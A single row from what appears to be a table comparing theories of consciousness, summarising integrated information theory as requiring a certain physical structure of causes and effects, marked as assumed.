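| Integrated information theory | For consciousness, a certain physical structure of causes and effects | Assumed |
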